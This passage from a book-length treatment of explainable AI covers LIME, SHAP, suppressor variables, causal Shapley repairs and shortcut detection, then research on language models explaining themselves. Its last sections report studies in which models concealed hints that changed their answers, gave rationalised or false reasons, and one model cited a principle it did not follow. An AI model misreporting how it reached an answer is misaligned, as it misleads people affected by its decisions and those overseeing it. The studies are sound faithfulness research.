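The weight π(z) is largest for the copies closest to the original. Engineers also limit the number of words or patches in g so that people can read it. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' opening example, a model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and a headache as contributing to the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as "evidence against it". Here "evidence" means only that the absence of fatigue lowered the output.

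Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides up the difference between the model's average output and its output in this case. The score of feature i is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all n features. The score is therefore how much learning feature i changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the features.

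Lundberg and Lee average over orders because the change from adding a feature usually depends on which features were added before it. With a linear model and independent features, the order makes no difference, and a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its value minus its average. If the typical successful borrower had the average value for every feature, SHAP would reproduce the earlier breakdown of the refused applicant's score.

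There are two common ways to calculate v(S). Conditional averaging takes the average output over cases that share the known features. Independent averaging fills in the unknown features with values from any case, whether or not the resulting combination ever occurs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional averaging and offer independent averaging as an approximation that is easier to compute.

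Counterfactual methods also identify factors by their effect on the output, but they search for a small change that would alter the decision instead of scoring every feature.

### A test and its control strip

A hypothetical laboratory test shows how a factor can determine a decision without being evidence for it. Half of the samples are infected (s = 1) and half are not (s = 0). Half of each group also has a background stain (d = 1). The test strip reacts to both infection and the stain, so its reading is x₁ = s + d. A control strip reacts only to the stain, and its reading x₂ equals d in 90% of samples.

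A model that makes the best use of both readings gives these probabilities of infection:

| Test strip (x₁) | Control strip (x₂) | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

One patient's sample reads 1 on the test strip and 0 on the control. Of every 1,000 samples, 250 read 1 on the test because they are infected and unstained, and another 250 because they are stained and uninfected. The control reads 0 for 225 of the first group and 25 of the second, so 225 of the 250 samples with this patient's readings are infected. The probability of infection is therefore 0.9, up from 0.5 before anyone read the strips. The model reports an infection.

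The control helped determine this result, since a reading of 1 would have reduced the probability to 0.1. But the control alone provides no information about infection, because it reads 0 for half of the 500 infected samples and half of the 500 uninfected ones. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. It has no association of its own with the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict, but the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

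Each reading's weight of evidence, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, depends on which reading comes first. If the test comes first, its reading of 1 has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the sample is infected, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Among samples with that test reading, the control reads 0 for 90% of infected samples and 10% of uninfected samples, so the control reading's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

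If the control comes first, its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A control reading of 0 means the sample has a 90% chance of being unstained. An infected sample then reads 1 on the test if it is unstained (probability 0.9), whereas an uninfected sample reads 1 only if it is stained (probability 0.1), so the test's weight is now ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9. The total is the same in either order, but all of it is assigned to whichever reading comes second.

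SHAP averages the two orders, but its scores depend on how it fills in the missing reading:

| What is known | Expected output, conditional averaging | Expected output, independent averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns differ only when the control is the one known reading. Among samples whose control reads 0, the test reads 0 in 45%, 1 in 50% and 2 in 5%. Conditional averaging uses these shares:

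0.45 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.5

Independent averaging uses the shares among all samples, which are 25%, 50% and 25%:

0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.7

With two features, each order has a probability of one half. The scores under conditional averaging are:

- Test: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2
- Control: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

Under independent averaging they are:

- Test: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1
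- Control: ½(0.7 − 0.5) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

Both pairs add up to 0.4, the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But independent averaging gives three quarters of the credit to a strip that cannot detect infection, because the averaging combines a test reading of 2 with a clean control five times as often as the two occur together in the laboratory.

LIME also credits the control. If its copies are the sample itself and the three that differ from it by one step in one reading, all weighted equally, the best linear formula adds 0.5 for each unit on the test and subtracts 0.53 if the control reads 1. A counterfactual method would report that the result would have been negative if the control had read 1. This is true if someone changes only the control reading typed into the model. But if the sample was infected and a technician actually stained it, the test would read 2 and the model would predict infection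 with certainty.

### The case against crediting suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue from results like these that popular methods are unfit for much of what people use them for. They propose a minimum requirement called the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives importance to a feature only when that feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target. The control strip has no such association, so any method that gives it importance fails the requirement.

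A linear model can give a suppressor more weight than the feature that contains the signal. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first feature contains the signal plus noise, and the second, the suppressor, contains only noise correlated with the noise in the first. The size of the suppressor's weight relative to the first feature's is c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ measure how much the noise varies in each feature. With a correlation of 0.8 and five times as much noise in the first feature, the best linear model gives the suppressor four times as much weight as the first feature.

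In medicine, suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model subtracts the blood pressure that is normal for the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, both versions of SHAP, counterfactuals and several gradient methods among those that assign importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values the result can depend on how v(S) is defined. They add that readable models have the same problem, because the weight on age in a short linear formula is just as easy to misread.

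The usual check of faithfulness would not reveal the problem either. Researchers often remove a feature that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the model's accuracy falls. In the laboratory example, removing the control strip lowers accuracy from 95% to 75%, so a method that credited the control would easily pass.

One of the three purposes Haufe and colleagues consider for these methods is checking a model against expert knowledge. A doctor who sees age near the top of the list, and knows that it is unrelated to the disease, might reject a model that works well. The reverse mistake is possible with a hiring model that gives weight to applicants' sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature, and the score does not show which.

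Another purpose is scientific discovery. A biologist who takes a high score as a sign that a gene is involved in a disease could spend years studying a gene that only helped the model correct another measurement. The third purpose is finding something to change. Replacing the control strip's reading would change the model's output but would not cure anyone. Haufe and colleagues call it "irresponsible" to apply such counterfactual advice to the target itself.

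The argument is convincing for these three purposes because they depend on facts about the world, which we cannot establish by observing how the model responds to altered inputs. The scores may still describe the model correctly, and a suppressor may sometimes be evidence.

### Evidence once something else is known

One could argue that the control strip's reading is evidence, because adding it to the test result raised the patient's probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.9, and anything that changes a probability that much is evidence in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a detective would not ignore a broken clock just because it doesn't identify the murderer without the coroner's report.

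The statistical association property is also too strict as a general rule, because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two coins each show +1 or −1 and the target is their product. Neither coin alone helps predict the product, but together they determine it. The property would forbid assigning importance to either coin. Martin and Haufe (2026) use this example in *cc-Shapley* to argue that measures that consider one feature at a time are insufficient, so one of the property's proponents accepts the objection.

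The property also concerns a feature in general, not its value in a particular case. The test strip is associated with infection because readings of 0 and 2 are conclusive, but this patient's reading of 1 is, on its own, no more informative than the control.

A single score therefore combines several things that could be reported separately. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, divide a feature's contribution to predictions into what it contributes alone, what it gains from interactions with other features, and what it gains or loses because it depends on them statistically. In their house-price example, longitude and latitude are of limited use separately but very useful together, because they give the exact location. Closeness to the sea is useful alone but redundant once the location is known.

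Their method, applied to all the laboratory's samples, shows that the test alone explains 50% of the variance in infection, the control alone explains none, and the two together explain 82%. Of the extra 32 points, about 24 come from the dependence between the strips and about 8 from their interaction. These figures measure how useful the strips are for predicting infection, not how a particular model used them. Even so, they show that the control contributes only in combination with the test.

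König and colleagues also show that the total can hide how features combine. In one of their examples, an interaction between two features raises their joint predictive power by exactly as much as redundancy lowers it. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it, just as they would if they were independent and their contributions added up.

### Showing what the model used

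Another reason to keep the control in the explanation is that the control can be faulty. If a supplier delivers a batch of control strips that always read 0, the model still gives a probability of 0.9 whenever the test reads 1, but the correct probability is now 0.5. A patient who wants to dispute the result needs to know that it depended on the control, and an explanation that removed every suppressor would leave out the faulty part.

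Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, recognise this when they design a method to give suppressors less credit. They relate the features to the output of a local approximation of the model instead of to the correct answers, because using the correct answers "would explain the task, not the model". Haufe and colleagues also accept that some users want to know which features a model uses, such as a developer who wants to remove the unused ones. But they object that a list of used features does not show what each one is for.

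The two sides therefore disagree less than the list of failed methods suggests. LIME and SHAP can help find factors that determined an outcome, which Leslie's definition requires. Showing that those factors are evidence also requires knowing how they relate to the target and to each other. For the control strip, the explanation could be that the model used it to rule out a stain, which is both true of the model and a reason to believe the result.

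### A causal repair

Martin and Haufe try to build this knowledge into the Shapley formula. In their main example, a patient has a blood glucose test for diabetes after ignoring the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. In this invented population 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are.

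A patient with a glucose reading of 125 who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast has a 96% probability of diabetes. If the patient ate 60 grams, the same reading implies a probability of only about 3%, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore tend to give a large breakfast a negative score, which someone could easily take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

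Statisticians call the cause of this mistake *collider bias*. Glucose is a "collider" because diabetes and breakfast both affect it. Diabetes and breakfast are unrelated in the population, but among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic.

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps the weights in the Shapley formula but replaces each change in the prediction with

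E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here E[Y | X] is the expected value of the target for someone with a given value of feature X. The term do(S) means that someone sets the values of the features in S instead of observing them. If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 125 by some outside means, the reading would no longer show anything about diabetes, and breakfast could not explain it. Breakfast therefore scores zero. Setting breakfast to 60 grams has the same effect on glucose as eating 60 grams, so the method still takes breakfast into account when scoring glucose, and glucose gets the credit. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores zero if the causal diagram contains no open path between it and the target.

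They tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. For each system, they compared one feature's coefficient before and after adding a second feature. When the second feature was almost purely a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. In a simulated diabetes example with three features, ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index reduced the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley scores were closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's separate association with the target. This result is weaker support because nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins.

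The method does not work for the laboratory example. The control strip detects the stain but does not cause it. If a technician sets the control to 0 by hand, the reading no longer indicates whether the sample is stained, so it no longer helps to interpret the test. Both strips score zero, although together they raised the probability by 0.4. Martin and Haufe assume that no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables, but here the unrecorded stain affects both strips.

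If the laboratory recorded the stain instead of the control reading, the method would work as intended, but the scores would still not sum to the total change in probability. An unstained sample with a test reading of 1 is certainly infected, so the probability rises by 0.5. The stain scores zero and the test scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their scores need not sum to the total, because the formula by design treats the feature under study differently from the others.

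An earlier proposal by Christopher Frye and colleagues preserves the total by counting causes before their effects instead of averaging over every order. The recorded stain would come first and score zero, and the test would get the full 0.5. Martin and Haufe object that a fixed order can give real evidence no credit. For example, if an illness causes fever and the fever causes flushed cheeks, flushed cheeks always come after fever and score zero, although they would be a useful sign to someone without a thermometer.

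All these repairs need a causal diagram, which experts often have to supply. They also require much more computation as features are added, since eight features already give 128 groups S for each feature. More basically, cc-Shapley, as Martin and Haufe present it, differs from Leslie's definition because it describes the best possible prediction from the data. Two laboratories with different models would get the same scores, even if one model ignored the test strip.

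### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure how often explanation methods credit the wrong features by testing them on data the researchers created themselves. Gjølbye and colleagues used images in which they knew where the informative shapes were. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the weights from a local approximation such as LIME's. It then uses real training cases near the one in question to measure how much each feature varies with the approximation's output. In the laboratory example, LIME gave the control strip slightly more weight than the test. Applying PatternLocal to those weights, with every sample counted equally, would reduce the control's score to about a quarter of the test's.

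Gjølbye and colleagues ran one of their tests on brain scans with artificial lesions. A network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones, and a good explanation should highlight the lesions. They measured how far, on average, the importance assigned by an explanation would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest distance possible in the image. Lower figures are better.

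| Method | All regions | Only regions scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

Over whole images, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did much worse than Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image changes from blank to the real one. PatternLocal came first only when the researchers kept the highest-scoring regions, which they argue is closer to how people use such maps. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied widely. The researchers also tuned these methods' settings using the known answers, which nobody has in ordinary use.

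PatternLocal did better on another benchmark, made of simple block shapes on noisy backgrounds. It clearly beat the other methods when the answer depended on a combination of two shapes. But when the shapes moved and rotated on a background with correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters that ignore the model did as well or better.

Another approach is to remove correlations from the data before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 explanation methods on the same kind of block shapes. Three of them brought average performance almost up to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied considerably between methods and models. In a simple two-feature problem, only partial regression removed the suppressor's weight. It replaces each feature with the part that the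 others cannot predict, and it was among the least effective transformations on the images, where each pixel depends on many others. Removing correlations therefore helps in some cases but gives no general protection against suppressors.

### Shortcuts that stop working

The opposite failure involves a factor that is strong evidence in the training data but worthless afterwards. Researchers call such a factor a *shortcut*, and the clouds in the tank story are an example. Ribeiro and colleagues found a shortcut in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

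If the two groups were equally large, the likelihood ratio for "Posting" would be 99 and its weight of evidence 4.6. Judged by these numbers alone, the word is much better evidence than a fever is of flu. But it came from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern in other collections. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

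LIME showed what the model used, but readers recognised the problem only because they knew what the word "Posting" meant. A suppressor can look just as irrelevant as that word, yet it would be a mistake to reject the laboratory model because control strips cannot detect infection.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation methods can separate shortcuts from harmless features. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, giving it a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "dog". In another version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal but could still act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

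The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network scored a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. In a similar experiment that used brightness instead of watermarks, on pictures of animals and vehicles, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

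The explanations hardly reflected this difference. When a watermark was present, all five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever pictures the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

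The watermark's importance scores were highest for networks trained without watermarks. Some of that importance may be real, because these networks performed slightly worse on watermarked pictures (0.87, down from 0.90). But this doesn't easily explain another experiment, in which Clark and colleagues reversed the number code for colours, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same, yet two of the methods scored the watermarked area as less important than the same area without a watermark. Their scores evidently depended heavily on the size of the pixel values.

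The experiment used only images and did not include LIME or counterfactuals, so it doesn't show that every method fails to detect shortcuts. It does undermine the common argument that a method can detect shortcuts because its map highlighted a watermark that turned out to be one. The map may have highlighted the watermark only because it was bright.

### What the evidence definition has to specify

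The control strip and the watermark both determine outcomes, so a definition based on whether determining factors "can" serve as evidence needs more detail to distinguish them. An explanation has to specify what the factor is evidence for. The control's reading of 0 is evidence that the model will report an infection, and a technician could change the report by altering the reading. Whether the reading is also evidence of infection is a separate question, and presumably the one that matters more to the patient.

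An explanation also has to state which other facts it takes as given for each factor, because a single score can't show how the factor's strength as evidence changes with what else is known. The clean control is no evidence of infection by itself, but given a test reading of 1, it multiplies the odds by nine. In the flu example, "temperature above 38°C" and "feels hot" are each evidence of flu on their own, but neither adds anything once the other is known.

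Finally, the explanation has to specify the population it applies to. Suppose a second laboratory uses the same strips, but only 10% of its samples have the stain. A test reading of 1 now favours infection by nine to one on its own, because a stain rarely causes it. A clean control multiplies those odds by nine, so the probability of infection is 81/82, or about 99%, compared with 90% for the same two readings in the first laboratory. If the second laboratory used the first one's model, it would underestimate the risk, and an explanation based on the first laboratory's records would give the test reading no weight on its own.

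With these additions, a determining factor counts as evidence if it makes a stated conclusion more probable than the other stated facts already make it, in the population the person belongs to. The control strip counts as evidence when the test reads 1, and the watermark does not count if it is equally common on cats and dogs. The explanation for the patient might read: "Your test strip reacted, which could mean an infection or a stain. The control strip showed no stain. Among samples at this laboratory with the same two readings, nine in ten are infected."

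## Explaining a model as if a person had reasoned

A technician who had worked out the result by hand could have given the same explanation to the patient whose test strip reacted. The explanation gives the readings, the laboratory's past results and the conclusion they support. Leslie's definition requires this kind of explanation, with a rationale as clear as if a reasoning person had reached the decision. The familiar form helps readers, but it can mislead them if they take it as a description of what happened inside the machine.

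### Beliefs, goals and chess computers

People usually explain what someone did by citing what that person believed and wanted. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent, whose beliefs and desires govern its choices, to predict and interpret its behaviour. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) uses Dennett's example of a chess computer to show the strategy's appeal. One could predict the computer's next move from physics, by calculating the flow of electrons, or from its design, by tracing millions of lines of code. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, and expect it to play one of the top four.

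People explain intentional actions by the agent's reasons, and unintended events by causes such as tiredness or a slippery floor. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argued in 2017 that autonomous machines should explain themselves in the same terms. They expected people to treat a robot that seems to act on purpose as an intentional agent, and so to look for its reasons. People could do this even if the robot had no reasons.

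Zerilli extends the stance to neural networks, such as one that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Facts about the prisoner serve as beliefs about the case, and patterns learned in training serve as general beliefs. The network might behave as if it believed that anyone over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Someone who knows this can predict a low-risk score for a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7. Zerilli thinks that something in the network plays a role similar to that of beliefs if talking this way makes its outputs easier to predict, but does not think that the network literally has beliefs.

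Such an explanation can also expose a bad reason. In another of Zerilli's examples, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its rule, expressed as a belief, is that snow in a picture indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows about wolves can reject that belief without studying the network's layers.

Describing these systems as having goals works less well than describing them as having beliefs. A thermostat restores the temperature after someone opens a window, and a chess program changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, but the risk model only reproduces the kind of response it learned in training. Zerilli concedes that the model's "desires" are trivial compared with its beliefs.

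### A double standard for machines?

Zerilli also argues from consistency that a machine that takes over a person's job should, other things being equal, meet the standard that applied to the person. When a local council bans tall buildings, it gives the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, such as a wish to protect nearby parks, and nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli compares both brains and neural networks to what the vision scientist David Marr described as processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a short statement of beliefs and aims is enough to assess the council's decision, it should usually be enough to assess a network's.

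Under this argument, an explanation must be plausible and must also predict what the system will do with other inputs. Zerilli proposes that it should predict at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their behaviour, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well stated reasons do this.

*Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, makes a similar comparison for models used in science. Experts often decide well but explain their decisions inaccurately. Oh cites studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which chess players who had found a familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the first. Oh argues that if we accept experts' judgements because of their track record, we can accept post-hoc explanations that have proved reliable in tests.

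However, the track record has to be one of good explanations, not just good decisions. A grandmaster's victories are evidence that a move was good, but not that the grandmaster's stated reasons for it were the real ones. Similarly, a model may predict defaults accurately even if the explanation given for its predictions is poor.

People and machines differ in several ways that count against judging their explanations by a single standard. One difference is that, according to Leslie, AI systems are not accountable. A caseworker who gives a false reason can face questions and lose their job. The tenant whose benefit the council suspended cannot hold a model to account in this way.

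People also share a lot of background, so a short explanation can convey more than its words. If a caseworker says "your record was out of date", the tenant can reasonably expect proof of a telephone call to make a difference. The points system, however, will return the same nine points until somebody changes the entry. A brief explanation in terms of beliefs therefore supports more expectations about a person than about a model, and some of those expectations will be wrong when applied to a model.

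Machines are also easier to test than people. The council can run its model on thousands of altered claims without harming anyone, while scanning councillors' brains would be intrusive and would reveal little about their votes. It would be strange to skip this test because people can't be tested the same way, especially when one faulty model can affect every claim in the city. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended a double standard for some situations, such as automated transport.

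Zerilli accepts exceptions to the presumption of equal treatment. Engineers need to see a system's workings to repair it, and some correlations make no sense without further investigation. For instance, a medical system might show that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, but this is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Explaining that the system "believes" asthma is a good sign would be accurate but incomplete, and a doctor who acted on that explanation could withhold the treatment that produced the pattern.

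On balance, these replies justify testing machines more strictly than people, but they do not show that someone subject to a decision needs the network's parameters, which did not help Lucie.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

A *rationalisation* makes a decision look reasonable without describing how it came about. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that position had mattered. The shoppers apparently believed what they said, so a rationalisation need not be a lie.

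Officials who are asked to explain a model as if a person had reasoned may mistakenly look for reasons that would have persuaded a sensible caseworker. Their letter to a tenant might mention rent arrears, which sound relevant, even though the model never received any information about them.

Zerilli requires an explanation to predict the system's behaviour, which would rule out many rationalisations, but not all. In a case much like Rudin's COMPAS example, Zerilli considers a model that uses a prisoner's age and criminal history but not race. An explanation that cited race might still predict the scores well. Zerilli calls this explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable if its predictions are accurate. It would fail Leslie's definition, because race did not determine the score. The prisoner could waste an appeal objecting to the use of race, and overlook a mistake in the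 criminal record.

Changing only the cited factor would reveal the problem. If race had determined the score, changing race while keeping age and criminal history the same should change the score, but here the score would stay the same.

### How much protection "as if" provides

Leslie's guide tells public bodies to avoid "anthropomorphic (or human-like) portrayals of AI systems" when they train staff. Explaining a model as if a person had reasoned is still compatible with this advice if the definition uses the person only to show how to set out an argument, and officials do not attribute the decision to that person.

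Leslie argues in the guide that in human action, the same agent intends both the plan and its execution, which is why people can hold one another accountable. With an AI system, these intentions belong to different people. Designers choose what the model is for and which features it uses, and an official later applies its result to someone. Leslie sees only "vacant mechanisms of data processing" between them. An explanation that presents the system as a single reasoner hides this division and the people who could answer for each part.

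The words "as if" offer little protection against that, because they appear in the guide and not in the letter. The council could write to the tenant, "The system noticed that you often change jobs and concluded that we were probably overpaying you." Or it could write, "You have changed employer twice this year and your record is eleven months old. We audited 500 earlier claims with the same score as yours and had overpaid 38% of them." The first version suggests that something considered the tenant's circumstances and might reconsider them. The second gives better evidence, and a reader can follow it without imagining that the system reasoned like a person.

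This is compatible with Zerilli's own argument, under which explanations need not mention beliefs if they are equally brief and predict equally well. The cognitive framing then mainly helps the person writing the letter, who can ask whether a reasonable caseworker would accept the stated facts as grounds for the conclusion.

### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can write explanations of its own answers. It learned from text in which people describe their beliefs and reasons, so its explanations tend to describe beliefs and reasons too, regardless of how it computed the answer.

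In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable substitute for the network, used it to identify the signals involved in the calculation, and checked some of their findings by altering signals in the original. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

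That description is a valid argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is a rationalisation because it misreports how the model reached the answer. This can happen without a motive to deceive. Training gave the model separate abilities to add and to describe addition, and nothing ensured that the two would match. Zerilli had assumed that networks trained for prediction would not rationalise because they are too simple to have deceptive motives.

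The model explained this sum after answering. In a *chain of thought*, a language model instead writes out steps before it answers, and *reasoning models* are language models trained to do this at length. Each written step becomes part of the input for what follows, so it can influence the answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating human step-by-step reasoning is itself a form of reasoning, because it can produce new information. If so, it may be too cautious to say only that these models act "as if" they reasoned.

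However, even a real reasoner can leave out what mattered, as the shoppers did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that logically correct steps may have nothing to do with the factors that led to the conclusion. The paper requires a faithful chain of thought to disclose, among other things, every critical cause of the answer.

### Hints that models did not mention

Researchers cannot easily list every cause of an answer, but they can add one and check whether the model's explanation includes it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a particular option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought explicitly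 described the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the cue.

The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which each model acknowledged the cue. The last column shows the best result from any non-reasoning model.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the suggested option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
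| A long argument for the option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A false record of the model's own earlier answer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Reasoning models did much better than the others, whose results resembled those reported for older models in 2023. But the reasoning models still left out most of the cues most of the time. Some switches would have happened anyway, since models changed their answers in 1% to 5% of cases without a cue, but the cues the researchers chose usually had a much larger effect.

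One question asked which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders. The correct answer was Mississippian, and the professor's supposed choice was Hohokam. A professor's opinion is some evidence about archaeology, so a model that wrote "I should respect the professor's choice" gave a weak but honest reason, of the kind Leslie's definition requires. Another response left out the professor and stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. That response replaced the factor that changed the answer with false evidence, even though it reads more like expert reasoning.

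Chua and Evans suggest that some training methods encourage such answers. Developers often train language models with a second model that scores their responses. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to score responses, it gave higher scores to those that concealed the cue. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have the scoring models that developers used.

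Another 2025 study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, used six types of hint. Its main results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The 39% does not contradict the 59% for the professor's opinion, because the rate depends heavily on the type of hint and on how strictly the judge reads the text.

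### The results of 2026

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each type of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The overall rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

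The best of these models therefore reported hints far more often than we would have expected from the 2025 results. But the measurement is uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A high rate for one kind of hint may also be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

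Most people who receive a decision will see only the final answer, or a summary of the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the result, and checked whether the chain of thought and the answer referred to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought did. In 32.4%, both did. A model can refer to a hint without admitting that it influenced the result, and any short answer leaves things out. But if a bank used such a model and copied its answer into a refusal letter, the applicant would often not see the only clue to what had changed the outcome.

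Hint tests also have a limited life, because they depend on models falling for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They propose a test that doesn't require a model to make a mistake. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Their measure is

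gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, and the gain is 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets. In most pairs, the cases differed in at most two ways. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. They helped least for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most for predicting diabetes, at 43%.

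Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the related case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, which would have been a respectable reason. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved, so it was not following that principle.

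In an income-prediction task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the cases differed in education or occupation than in sex or race, so concealed prejudice does not seem to be the usual cause of such failures. Part of the remaining error comes from models that give different answers when asked the same question twice.

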